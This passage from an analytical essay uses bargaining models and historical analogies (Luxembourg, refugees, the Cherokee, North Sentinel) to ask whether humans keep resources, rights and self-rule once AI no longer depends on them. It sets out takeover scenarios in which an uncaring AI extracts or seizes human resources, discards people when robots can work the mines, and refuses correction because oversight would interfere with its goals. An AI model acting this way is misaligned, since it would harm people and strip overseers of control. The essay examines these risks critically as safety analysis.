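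Even when a good share exists, humans may not get it, because the AI may be the stronger bargainer. Suppose θ is 0.7, γ is 0, x̄ is 0.05 and δ is 0.5, so humans would lose half their former payoff if talks failed. The condition for a good share holds, but an AI with all the bargaining power would offer humans only what they need to do as well as they would without a deal. That is about 0.076 of the resources, and it would leave them half as well off as before AI. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of values. The condition held in 62 percent of them, but humans did better than before AI, without the AI caring about them, in only 37 percent. He warns that these figures reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

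He also traces one illustrative path on which AI gains independence and bargaining power together. On this path, x_h is a third, and a good share exists until θ reaches two thirds. But humans fall below their old standard when θ is only about 0.34, at which point the AI would still lose around two thirds of its output without them. If something like this happened, people would become worse off long before the AI stopped needing them.

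The outcome also depends on δ. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, they keep their old standard of living when bargaining fails, even with no leverage, so the condition does not matter.

### A state's leverage and a citizen's

Mohseni applies his model to humans and AI, not to states, so this extension is not his, and the numbers are rough. In this example, France takes the AI's place and Luxembourg takes the humans'. Luxembourg produces about 3 percent of the two countries' combined output, so a share of about 0.03 would keep Luxembourgers as well off as they are. France could produce nearly as much without Luxembourg, which makes 1 − θ very small, perhaps 0.01, and that would not be enough by itself. But other members of the European Union buy more than half of France's exports, and attacking a fellow member would put that trade and France's alliances at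 risk. The resulting loss, γ, could easily exceed 3 percent of output, which would be enough to keep Luxembourgers as well off as they are, though most of γ depends on other states.

Most citizens are in the opposite position. One person can do a government little damage, and even an organised people suffers heavily when it makes itself hard to rule. But citizens together do nearly all the work and pay most of the taxes, so 1 − θ is close to 1. If machines raised θ to 1, Luxembourg would lose a protection it hardly uses, while citizens would lose most of theirs. This is a strong reason to doubt that we can learn much from Luxembourg's survival about people whom nobody needs. They would have to rely on γ, as Luxembourg does, but without neighbouring states bound by treaty to defend them.

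The division is not clean. Djibouti depends partly on 1 − θ for its survival, and so does Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Some peoples have kept their rights because they were dangerous to rule, which is a form of γ.

Because γ is a fraction of the strong party's output, it can also shrink even if the weak party's weapons stay the same. Sabotage that destroys 15 percent of an economy would destroy only 1.5 percent of an economy ten times as large. Luxembourg would face the same problem if France grew so rich that it no longer cared about losing European trade.

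### Suppliers who can undercut one another

The strong party may need something badly without needing any particular supplier. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the AI depends on, each gets only what it would have had if bargaining failed.

Suppose an AI needs workers for a power station, and either of two towns can provide them. People in each town would have a payoff of 0.3 without the deal. If the first town asks for 0.6, the second can ask for 0.5 and win the work, so the first then asks for 0.4. They keep undercutting each other until one of them accepts 0.3, which means it gains nothing from being needed. The AI gives the town 0.3 whether the power station provides a tenth of the AI's electricity or all of it.

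Qatar's economy would stop without foreign workers, who make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private companies. But employers can recruit from Nepal, India, Bangladesh or Kenya, so many of these workers earn low wages. Qatari citizens live far better, though they contribute much less labour.

The result also applies to small states. Ethiopia shipped most of its goods through Assab, in Eritrea, until the two countries went to war in 1998, and then moved the trade to Djibouti. In January 2024 it signed a memorandum with Somaliland on sea access. Each alternative port limits what Djibouti can charge. Taiwan is in a stronger position because no other country can yet make advanced chips on the same scale, though the United States has subsidized factories at home to depend on Taiwan less.

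Groups can escape the result by controlling the supply together, as Solidarity's strikers did when they refused to settle separately. Minimum wages and the vote similarly stop individual citizens from bidding away their own rights. The leverage of being needed therefore belongs to citizens as a group, and an individual who can't join with others already has little of it.

People who control a bottleneck can keep leverage while everyone else loses it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls the chips and other inputs that the AI relies on. This group stays above its old standard without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. The other 95 percent already need the AI to care about them a great deal at θ = 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority bargain less well and lose more in a conflict. If they were on equal terms with the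 small group, they would need no care at θ = 0.5. The small group might share its gains, but the majority would then depend on its goodwill.

### Objections to the model

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. Computing power is limited, so it is profitable to use AI where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people, just as a lawyer who types quickly may still hire a typist. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

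Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1. Humans also need 1 − θ to be greater than x_h, or some γ to make up the difference. A typist who raises the AI's output by 1 percent cannot get a fifth of the world's resources to live on in return. He can collect even the 1 percent only if no other typist is available. Competition among AI systems for human workers would push the workers' pay up, but never above 1 − θ.

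Another objection is that AI could make the world so rich that supporting people would take almost none of its resources. If resources became a hundred times as productive in human hands, x_h would fall to 0.01. Mohseni agrees that people would then need few resources to be satisfied. But at θ = 1 and γ = 0, an AI that doesn't care about them would still lose a hundredth of its output by leaving them a hundredth of the resources, and it would have no reason to accept that loss.

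The AI would accept this if it cared enough about humans. With θ at 1, its degree of care, α, has to be at least κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63). At x_h = 0.2, that is about 0.76 if κ is 10, and 0.997 if κ is 1,000. These values depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but the required α rises with κ in any units, because a more capable AI gives up more of its goal for each unit it leaves to humans. But in a related formula that gives the AI all the bargaining power, the required α stays well below 1 if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability.

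The strongest reply to Mohseni, in my view of the argument's structure, attacks his assumption about what AI wants.

Mohseni assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that every extra unit of resources is worth more to it as it becomes more capable. An AI that wanted something limited, such as running a power grid well, would soon have all it needed and could leave people alone while giving up little. Matthew Barnett has similarly argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that this could be true. When he reran his simulations with a goal whose value does not grow with capability, no combination of values required α to reach 0.9. But he thinks open-ended goals are likely to give an AI reason to take more, since almost any such goal is easier to reach with more resources.

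He adds that people may want more than consumption. If they also value being able to correct the AI, even an AI with limited goals has a reason to refuse correction, because it might stop the AI from getting what it wants. The AI accepts correction only if it cares enough about people, and it has to care more when oversight is more effective, because effective oversight is more likely to interfere with its goals. Of the three levels of survival, an AI with limited goals could easily leave people their lives and comforts, but it would still have to care about them to some degree to leave them self-rule.

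Very unequal partners in biology sometimes stay together for a very long time, which seems to offer a hopeful precedent. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. American farmers kept more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s, but about 3 million remained by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them.

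### A higher standard than staying alive

Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI, which is the highest of the three levels of survival. People could fall well short of it without anyone dying, as could happen in the example where a dominant AI left humans half as well off as before.

The same arithmetic can be applied to bare survival, though Mohseni does not do this. Suppose people need only 0.02 of the resources to stay alive, a tenth of x_h. At θ = 0.9 and γ = 0 the AI would give up as much as 0.1, so exchange could keep them alive, provided that x̄ is also below 0.1. The weak can therefore survive even if the strong party depends on them much less than it would have to for them to live well. But at θ = 1 and γ = 0 the limit is zero, so an uncaring AI has no reason to leave them even the 0.02, and their survival would depend on whether it wanted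 what they had.

### Work in 2026

People are still a long way from that point. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that workers have received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century. That share understates dependence because it measures what employers pay for work, not what would be lost if the work stopped. Without people to run power stations, mines and chip factories, today's AI systems would soon shut down, so θ is close to zero.

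Governments still depend on workers' taxes too. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models automation in the European Union, whose members mostly tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automating more of the public sector strains budgets in all but two member states, because governments lose more in taxes than they save on staff. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the strain. That strain gives European governments a reason either to keep people in work or to tax capital more, which would make them less dependent on workers.

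The clearest signs of replacement are among the young. Irwin and colleagues cite 2025 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI were losing ground while experienced workers were not. Beginners have the least leverage from withholding their work, because an employer can replace them with software or other beginners. Irwin and colleagues still consider it an open question whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

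## Rival powers, exit and recognition

Besides Ethiopia's need for its port, Djibouti is protected by the four foreign governments that keep soldiers there, because an invader would have to deal with them. A weak party that can neither hurt a strong one nor offer it much may still survive because another strong party objects. Small states have long relied on this. A citizen who fears his own government has to look for help abroad, usually from another government that will let him in.

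### Sheltering behind a rival

Strong states often protect weak ones because they distrust other strong states. In 1839 Britain joined the other great powers in guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality, largely because it did not want a rival to hold the coast opposite its own. Germany invaded anyway in August 1914, and Britain went to war the same day. Belgium spent most of the next four years under occupation but regained its independence when the war ended.

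Luxembourg had a weaker guarantee. In 1867 the great powers collectively promised to protect its neutrality, but the British government soon explained that this obliged nobody to act unless the others did too. Germany, one of the guarantors, occupied Luxembourg two days before it entered Belgium, and no country went to war over Luxembourg. In 1949 Luxembourg became a founding member of NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. American troops in West Germany made the promise easier to believe, because a Soviet army on its way to Luxembourg would have had to fight them.

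Suppose three great powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and a small state has a strength of 1. If the strongest power tries to take the small state, the other two can oppose it with a combined strength of 60, and they have a reason to, because either could be next. If the strongest power has 60 instead, the others have only 40 between them and cannot stop it. The small state's own strength makes no difference in either case. Hendrycks's pool of AI agents has the same limit, since the others can restrain the strongest agent only if they are stronger together.

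One power can dominate a region without dominating the world. In November 1956 Hungary declared itself neutral and appealed to the United Nations, but no Western army came, because Western governments would not risk a world war over a country in the Soviet sphere. Yugoslavia, which had broken with Stalin in 1948 and had no Soviet troops on its soil, accepted American aid and stayed independent.

Rivalry between stronger powers can also destroy a weak state, as Fazal's work on buffer states shows, unless one rival would clearly fight to keep the other out. A promise of protection helps only if whoever makes it keeps it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014.

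### Leaving

People have an advantage over states such as Luxembourg, which cannot move away from Germany, because they can emigrate. Emigration gives a person some of the protection that an alliance gives a country, by putting another ruler between him and the one he fears.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to leave any country but no right to settle in another. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids its parties to send refugees back to persecution but does not oblige them to help anyone reach their territory, so a government can avoid most of the duty by keeping people from arriving.

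At the end of 2024 the United Nations refugee agency counted 42.7 million refugees, and 73.5 million people who had fled their homes without leaving their country. About two thirds of the refugees were in a country next to their own, and nearly three quarters were in poor or middle-income countries. Governments resettled about 189,000 refugees that year, fewer than one in two hundred, from the places where they first found shelter.

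Several borders have since become harder to cross. The United States stopped most asylum claims at its southern border in January 2025, and in October it cut its yearly ceiling on refugee admissions from 125,000 to 7,500. Poland suspended asylum claims at its border with Belarus in March 2025. More than two million Afghans returned from Iran and Pakistan that year, many because those governments expelled them.

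A ruler can also stop people from leaving. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left that way within weeks. Their departure encouraged the protests at home that brought down the government.

Emigration restrains a ruler only if losing the people who leave hurts him. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, some 200,000 French Protestants fled, although he had forbidden them to leave. Brandenburg, which was short of skilled workers, offered them land and tax exemptions and gained from taking them in, but Louis did not change his policy. Nearly eight million people have left Venezuela since 2014, but their leaving did not bring down Nicolás Maduro. Emigration can even help a ruler by removing the people most likely to oppose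 him.

People who cannot leave may still get help from abroad. After a failed uprising in 1991, hundreds of thousands of Iraqi Kurds fled towards Turkey, which closed its border to them. American, British and French forces then set up a protected zone in northern Iraq, where Kurds have largely governed themselves ever since. But two weeks into the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the United Nations Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. The Kurds had allied armies nearby after the Gulf War, and Turkey, a NATO member, wanted them to go home. The Tutsi of Rwanda had neither advantage.

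Exit and appeals to outside powers require more than one ruler. If a single government or AI system controlled every country, a citizen would have nowhere to go and nobody outside to appeal to.

### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson works out how exit and a ruler's self-interest might protect people from a superintelligent AI. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. To make paperclips, it needs zinc, which people own, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then weakens the people's position step by step.

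At first, people can punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI prefers stealing to buying, but it prefers buying to being punished for stealing, so its choice depends on whether people would carry out their threat. If people would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish it, and the AI expects this and buys. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, and the AI steals. Thompson adds that tolerating a few thefts may be sensible, as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

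He next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong AIs rule nearby and people can move part of their zinc production to one of them. The AI can now skim, taking some of the zinc but leaving enough for people to prefer staying. If it ever takes everything, they leave for good. Let S be what the AI gets in a period when it takes everything, T what it gets in a period when it skims, and s what it gets in each period after people have left, with S > T > s. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value the AI places today on one unit of zinc it will get next period.

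Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing once and living with the results is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, δ must be at least 0.5. An AI that values next year's zinc more than half as much as this year's will therefore hold back.

This case depends on the neighbouring AI taking less from newcomers than the local one would. Thompson assumes that it does, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is kinder. He also assumes that people can get in. The neighbour would presumably admit them for what they produce, so exit in the model is more like the French Protestants' flight to Brandenburg than the flight of refugees whose work nobody wants. AIs that compete for people might also offer them better terms, but according to Mohseni, how much the AIs depend on people limits how good those terms can be.

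Thompson then supposes that people can't leave and live under one AI with no rival. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who settles down to rule a territory does better by taxing it than by looting it, because he benefits from what it produces later. If the AI takes everything, people have no reason to make as much zinc afterwards, and its income falls from S to s, just as it did when they could leave. The condition on δ is the same. Thompson expects an AI to meet it easily, because a program with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. It might also commit itself to a fixed tax rate or to due process if people would then produce more.

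People get nothing in return for this tax. Thompson writes that the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves them, since a patient owner would provide food, health care and education whenever these raised output in the long run. The argument therefore gives people reason to expect survival and perhaps some welfare, but not self-rule.

Rulers without rivals can still be impatient. King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908, and his agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber by taking hostages and killing people. The vines were running out, and Asian plantations were about to undercut the price, so he had little reason to care what the country would produce in twenty years.

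Thompson's last case is an AI with no long-term stake. It gets one chance to take zinc, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same supply. He adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People first choose how much to produce. Because the AI would steal any surplus, they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose a purchase is worth 50 to the AI, and it could gain 30 by spending its time on something else. It will pay in advance if it values delivery a little later at least 0.6 times as much as delivery now.

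Unlike a strike, this refusal to produce needs no organisation, because nobody gains from producing a surplus that the AI will steal. In Thompson's list of payoffs, people who receive an advance do as well as people who could punish the AI, and better than people who pay tax to a patient one, although he presents their case as the bleakest. They do well because this AI can take goods but apparently cannot make anyone work. If it could force people to mine zinc, it would not need to pay them in advance. Thompson considers slavery only for a ruler with a long-term stake.

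He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares too little about the future. If he is right, an AI can have hostile goals and overwhelming strength without destroying the people under it.

### When the mine is worth more than the miners

Apart from punishment, all the protections in the model come from the AI's interest in what people will produce later. In a footnote, Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, as Noah Smith does in his argument about jobs. The AI would save its computing power for more valuable work, such as engineering problems in space, and leave the mining to people.

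That works if the AI is short of computing power, but fails if it is short of mines. Suppose a town produces 100 tonnes of zinc a year, keeps 40 to live on and hands over 60, and that robots in the same mine would earn the AI 80 tonnes a year after their costs. If the AI gets rid of the townspeople, its later income s is 80 instead of 20. With S at 100 and T at 60, the condition requires δ to be at least 40/20, or 2, which is impossible because δ cannot exceed 1.

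No amount of patience on the AI's part would save the town, and patience would even count against it, because a patient AI gives more weight to the 20 extra tonnes it would get every year. Thompson rules this out by assuming that T is larger than s, meaning that the people are worth more to the AI than the place they occupy. The assumption is reasonable for a ruler who needs subjects, but an AI that could run its own mines might not need them.

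Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for instance through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since an AI that wants nothing people have would not accept payment, and one that wants what they have could take it, unless it would lose more by taking it than by bargaining. The argument also needs somebody to enforce the bargain.

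### States that others keep in being

Some states have survived although they could barely govern. Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, counted more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 1958 and the summer of 1981. At various times the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had lost control of large parts of their territory. When rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's copper province in 1977 and 1978, the army could not stop them, and President Mobutu had to call in foreign help. Yet no state in the region had broken up or been forcibly absorbed by a neighbour.

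The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly of force over a territory. Jackson and Rosberg point out that by this definition some African countries were not states, or were states only some of the time. These countries kept their seats at the United Nations because other governments still treated them as states. Jackson and Rosberg distinguish empirical statehood, which means actual control, from juridical statehood, which means the legal standing that other states confer.

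Jackson and Rosberg's best evidence is the contrast between two neighbours, Lesotho and the Transkei. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, became independent from Britain with the approval of other states. The Transkei, a territory that the apartheid government declared independent, had as much real government as some African states. But only South Africa recognised it, and Jackson and Rosberg expected its survival to depend on apartheid. South Africa reabsorbed the Transkei in 1994, when apartheid ended, and Lesotho is still independent.

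Jackson and Rosberg give four reasons why Africa's colonial borders held. African nationalism had won independence for the colonies as they stood, so their borders came to seem legitimate. Almost every government in the region feared losing territory, and so had a reason to oppose any precedent for changing borders. International organisations supported the existing borders, and powers outside Africa were reluctant to intervene without an invitation. Later events mostly fit this account. Eritrea and South Sudan became new states in 1993 and 2011, but both had the consent of the governments they left.

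The reluctance of outside powers matters a great deal, because recognition cannot stop an army that is willing to ignore it. Ethiopia belonged to the League of Nations when Italy invaded in 1935. Italy annexed it the next year, and by the end of 1938 Britain and France had both recognised the conquest. Recognition protects states better now because a norm against conquest has developed since 1945.

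In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, Jackson uses the term quasi-states for weak states that are independent "largely by international courtesy". Their governments have negative sovereignty, the right to be left alone, but little positive sovereignty, the ability to govern well. An equally weak group of people without recognition can't count on this courtesy. Jackson and Rosberg note that in the late nineteenth century Europeans treated only Ethiopia and Liberia as states in sub-Saharan Africa, and regarded everyone else there as available for colonisation.

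### Who recognises a person

The society of states kept Zaire in existence but did much less for Zaireans. Jackson and Rosberg write that this society does not "protect individuals or private groups from their governments". Its central rule is that governments should leave one another alone, which often conflicts with any duty to help one another's people.

Somalia wanted the Somali-inhabited parts of Kenya and Ethiopia. At the founding meeting of the Organisation of African Unity in 1963, the Kenyan delegation replied that if the Somalis did not want to live in Kenya, "they are perfectly free to leave us and our territory". On this view, the border belonged to the state, and people on the wrong side of it had only the right to leave.

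Weak states support one another because each wants the same rule to protect it. Citizens may also want the same protection as one another, but they usually have to get it from the government that threatens them, which controls the courts, the police and the passport office. Foreign governments can condemn the mistreatment of a citizen, but few of them lose anything when it happens.

Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law left most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, without a nationality. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh, yet Myanmar remained a recognised state throughout.

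International courts are a partial substitute. In March 2025 police in Manila arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, on an International Criminal Court warrant for killings in his war on drugs, and flew him to The Hague. The court has no police of its own, and it got custody of Duterte because he was out of office and the new government had fallen out with him. Victims can rarely expect as much while their ruler is still in control, and no outside court could hold a single dominant world power to account.

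### Law among the strong

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person with few skills to offer needs his new neighbours to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights", but he does not need them to share his values. People could likewise live comfortably on what they own, so long as the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law that they use among themselves.

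The argument depends heavily on the last condition. Robots that are stronger than people may be equal to one another, and they would need some way to settle disputes without fighting. If one of them could seize a person's house because he was weak, any robot that might someday fall behind the others would have reason to worry about its own property. The robots would therefore protect people as a side effect of protecting themselves. African governments defended one another's borders for a similar reason.

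*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, starts out doubting that law would protect people once AI was far more powerful than they were, but ends up somewhat closer to his view. On its first analysis, a powerful creature would take a person's property whenever the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner might produce with it. The townspeople with their zinc mine are in this position, and law can save them only by making theft costly enough, for instance because the other robots would punish the thief.

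But the strong can apply one law to themselves and another to the weak. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce it. The state gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, and in 1838 American soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee west, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. White Georgians did not conclude that their own farms were in danger, because the distinction between them and the Cherokee was clear to everyone. It would be at least as easy to distinguish people from machines.

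Mohseni replies to Hanson that if people have no leverage, a law can bind the strong only if something strong enforces it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much it cares about them. If it is a restraint built into the AI itself, that restraint is a form of alignment, which the law was meant to replace. Mohseni concludes that under binding institutions, the question becomes whether the enforcer cares about people.

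The reply doesn't fully hold if many AIs enforce the law together, because each may uphold it for its own security even if it cares about nobody. This is Hanson's best case. It requires that no AI can overpower the others, and that they don't agree to exclude people from the law's protection, as white Georgians excluded the Cherokee.

People would also need to notice when somebody broke the law. Tony Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the usual checks on rulers assume that the ruled are roughly as able as their rulers. A parliament can supervise a central bank because its members, with some help, can follow what the bank is doing and can take its powers away. This no longer works if the ruler is a superintelligent AI that understands its supervisors far better than they understand it. Checks that used to be independent also start to fail together,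 because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the ruler. A retired person on Hanson's plan might have to trust the robots' accounts of what his investments were worth.

### Justice between unequals

David Hume thought that law would not reach the very weak in the first place. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice exists because it is useful. Rules of property let people of similar strength live together without constant fighting. Hume imagines rational creatures too weak ever to make people feel their resentment. Between people and these creatures there would be no fighting to prevent, so the rules would have no use. The creatures would have to give up at once anything people wanted because, as he writes, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

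This is nearly the opposite of Hanson's retirement, in which the weak live on property that the strong respect. But Hume treats the strong as a single group, while in Hanson's account they need rules among themselves. If robbing the weak made the strong less safe from each other, rules against it would be useful even by Hume's standard.

Hume also wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in this position, and to drop every restraint of justice and "even of humanity". He did not think the Indians were as helpless as his imaginary creatures, so the Europeans' error about how unequal the parties were had been enough to deprive the Indians of whatever justice he thought they were owed. By his own account, humanity, the only protection he had left his creatures, also failed to protect the Indians.

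The philosopher John Rawls gave rough equality a similar place in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His "circumstances of justice" are the conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary. People share a territory and have similar enough powers that "no one among them can dominate the rest". Everyone is open to attack, and others can unite to block anyone's plans. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not so scarce that it breaks down.

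In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) ask whether these conditions would hold between human beings and AI systems that counted as persons. In Rawls's later work, a person is anyone with two capacities. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them for their own sake. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person. They do not think today's systems are persons, and they doubt that such capacities would appear without deliberate design.

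An artificial person would differ from a human one in most of the ways that keep human beings roughly equal. Even if it were only about as capable as an ordinary adult, it could copy itself easily, restore itself from an earlier version and last indefinitely. Only the supply of computers would limit its numbers. It would need electricity instead of food and shelter, so it might depend less on sharing scarce resources with people, although data centres still draw on the same power supply. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether such a person would be roughly our equal in Rawls's sense. They also ask how many votes it should have in a fair election if it can split into copies and merge them again, a case that "one person, one vote" was not designed for.

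They worry most about whether cooperation would still be necessary. For Rawls, rough equality and scarcity explain why self-interested people would accept fair terms. If those conditions fail, an artificial person might be able to cooperate on fair terms but have no need to. They recall Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city.

The weak would still have claims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that persons are entitled to make claims on society however different their powers are, and Rawls treats everyone above a minimum as fully equal, without ranking them by ability. Rough equality gives the strong a self-interested motive to honour those claims. An artificial person with a working sense of justice could have another motive, because on Rawls's definition it would want to keep fair terms for their own sake. An AI system that had power but no sense of justice would have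 neither motive.

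## What restrains the strong party

A strong party with no sense of justice may still leave a weak one alone. It may want nothing the weak party has, or it may have better uses for its effort. Its own public or officials may object. It may care, at least a little, about what happens to the weak. These restraints don't require the weak party to be dangerous, useful or under anyone's protection, so in principle they could hold across any gap in power, but the weak party has no say in whether they last.

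### How the restraints add up

Suppose a weak party cannot resist, has nothing to trade and has no protector. Let G be what the strong party would gain by taking what the weak have instead of getting the same thing elsewhere. Let E be the value of whatever else it could do with the effort, O what it would lose because its own people objected, and C the weight it gives to the harm. It holds back as long as

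G ≤ E + O + C.

A government might value an island at 10 and weigh three restraints against taking it: 4 for what the effort is worth elsewhere, 3 for the objections it would face and 5 for its concern for the islanders. The restraints add up to 12, so the island is safe. If somebody finds oil and the island's value rises to 50, the government takes it, though it cares about the islanders as much as before. One restraint can be enough. A worthless island is safe even from a government that faces no objections and cares about nobody, because the effort is worth more elsewhere. A weak party's survival therefore doesn't show what protects it, or what would happen if one of the restraints disappeared.

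### Barnett's argument from neglect

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, makes an argument for optimism that depends very little on people being good. He points out that people are often selfish, dishonest and cruel, yet they mostly get along, even across huge gaps in wealth and power. Some groups have almost no power compared with the United States, and they survive even though Americans don't particularly care about them.

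Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people with no regular army, seems able to survive whether or not Americans are kind, need anything from it or even know where it is. If obscure peoples could survive only when the powerful cared about them, we would expect many more of them to have vanished. Vanuatu also suits the debate about AI better than Luxembourg does, because the gap in power between it and the United States is close to extreme.

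One critic replied to Barnett that survival is too low a standard, and that he should ask whether the weak suffer serious harm or exploitation. The critic asked for cases in which one person holds power over another with little risk of punishment and the weaker person is reasonably safe. The examples that came to the critic's mind all looked bad: dictators, slaveholders and husbands in highly patriarchal societies. The critic also thought that the United States leaves weak countries alone because it now gains more from trade than from force, and pointed out that larger differences in technology had led to colonialism.

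The two sets of cases differ in what the strong party wants. A slaveholder wants labour and obedience that only the person he holds can give him, so G is high. That person is already within reach, so E is close to zero. Vanuatu is an ocean away from a country that can buy whatever Vanuatu sells from somebody else. A citizen, like a slave, is within reach of the strong party, but a ruler of millions has no particular interest in most of them.

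Barnett replied by questioning the assumption that the strong go unpunished. The risk of punishment depends on norms and laws, and he expects AI systems to follow norms that include not murdering humans, unless nearly all of them turn out to be severely misaligned. In April 2024, he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that he doubts any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might be much cleverer than everyone else and still have no reason to attack the government.

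In his forecast, therefore, the strong party remains among others who can punish it. The critic's cases are ones where nobody can, and Barnett does not claim that kindness would restrain the strong party then. He writes that he has little faith in the inherent kindness of human nature. The American example does not show what a strong party would do if nobody could punish it, because Vanuatu is a member of the United Nations and the American government has voters, courts and allies to consider.

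### North Sentinel Island

The people of North Sentinel, a small Indian island in the Bay of Bengal, have no state, no trade and no allies. Estimates put their number at around 50. They have killed a few intruders with bows and arrows, but they could not do India significant harm.

*The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* allows the islands' chief official to designate reserved areas where aboriginal tribes live and to ban outsiders from entering them without a pass. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. A notice of April 1957 made North Sentinel a reserved area. M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India told The Hindu that the administration ended all contact expeditions after 1996, and that the police, coast guard and navy patrol the waters to keep poachers away. India did not punish the North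 Sentinel islanders who killed John Allen Chau, an American who had landed there in November 2018.

The Sentinelese have kept their lives, their self-rule and, as far as outsiders can tell, their old way of living. Their case supports the hopeful reading better than any small state does, because the gap in power really is extreme. But all four restraints are present. The island is small and isn't worth building a harbour on, and India has more pressing things to do. Anthropologists inside the government argue for leaving the islanders alone, and in the policy they drafted, they ask officials to respect the islanders' right to their land.

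India's lack of interest alone would not have kept people away. Missionaries, tourists and poachers want to go there, and Sasikumar worries that they will pay poor fishermen to take them. The government has to spend money to keep Indians and foreigners out, so its officials' objections and concern matter.

But nobody has offered those officials much incentive to change their minds. Drishti IAS, a company that coaches candidates for India's civil service examinations, reports that some researchers think the Sentinelese escaped interference because their land had little commercial attraction, unlike that of other Andaman peoples. The Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when the British founded a penal colony in the Andamans in 1858, but epidemics and the loss of their land had reduced them to 19 by 1961.

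### Great Nicobar

The 1957 notice also lists Great Nicobar, an island further south where the Shompen, a few hundred hunter-gatherers, live alongside the Nicobarese. It has the same law and government as North Sentinel, but it lies close to the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. India wants to build a port, an airport, a power plant and a township there. According to *As NGT clears Great Nicobar project, a look at its strategic importance* in The Indian Express, the project covers 166 of the island's 910 square kilometres and would require cutting down almost a million trees.

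The regulation that protects the tribes also lets the government bypass it. The chief official may change the boundaries of a reserved area, and may allot unoccupied government land inside one to outsiders if he thinks it is in the public interest. In February 2026 India's environmental tribunal cleared the project. AFP's *India court clears mega project on sensitive island* (2026) reported that the Nicobarese feared losing ancestral land, which the 2004 tsunami had devastated.

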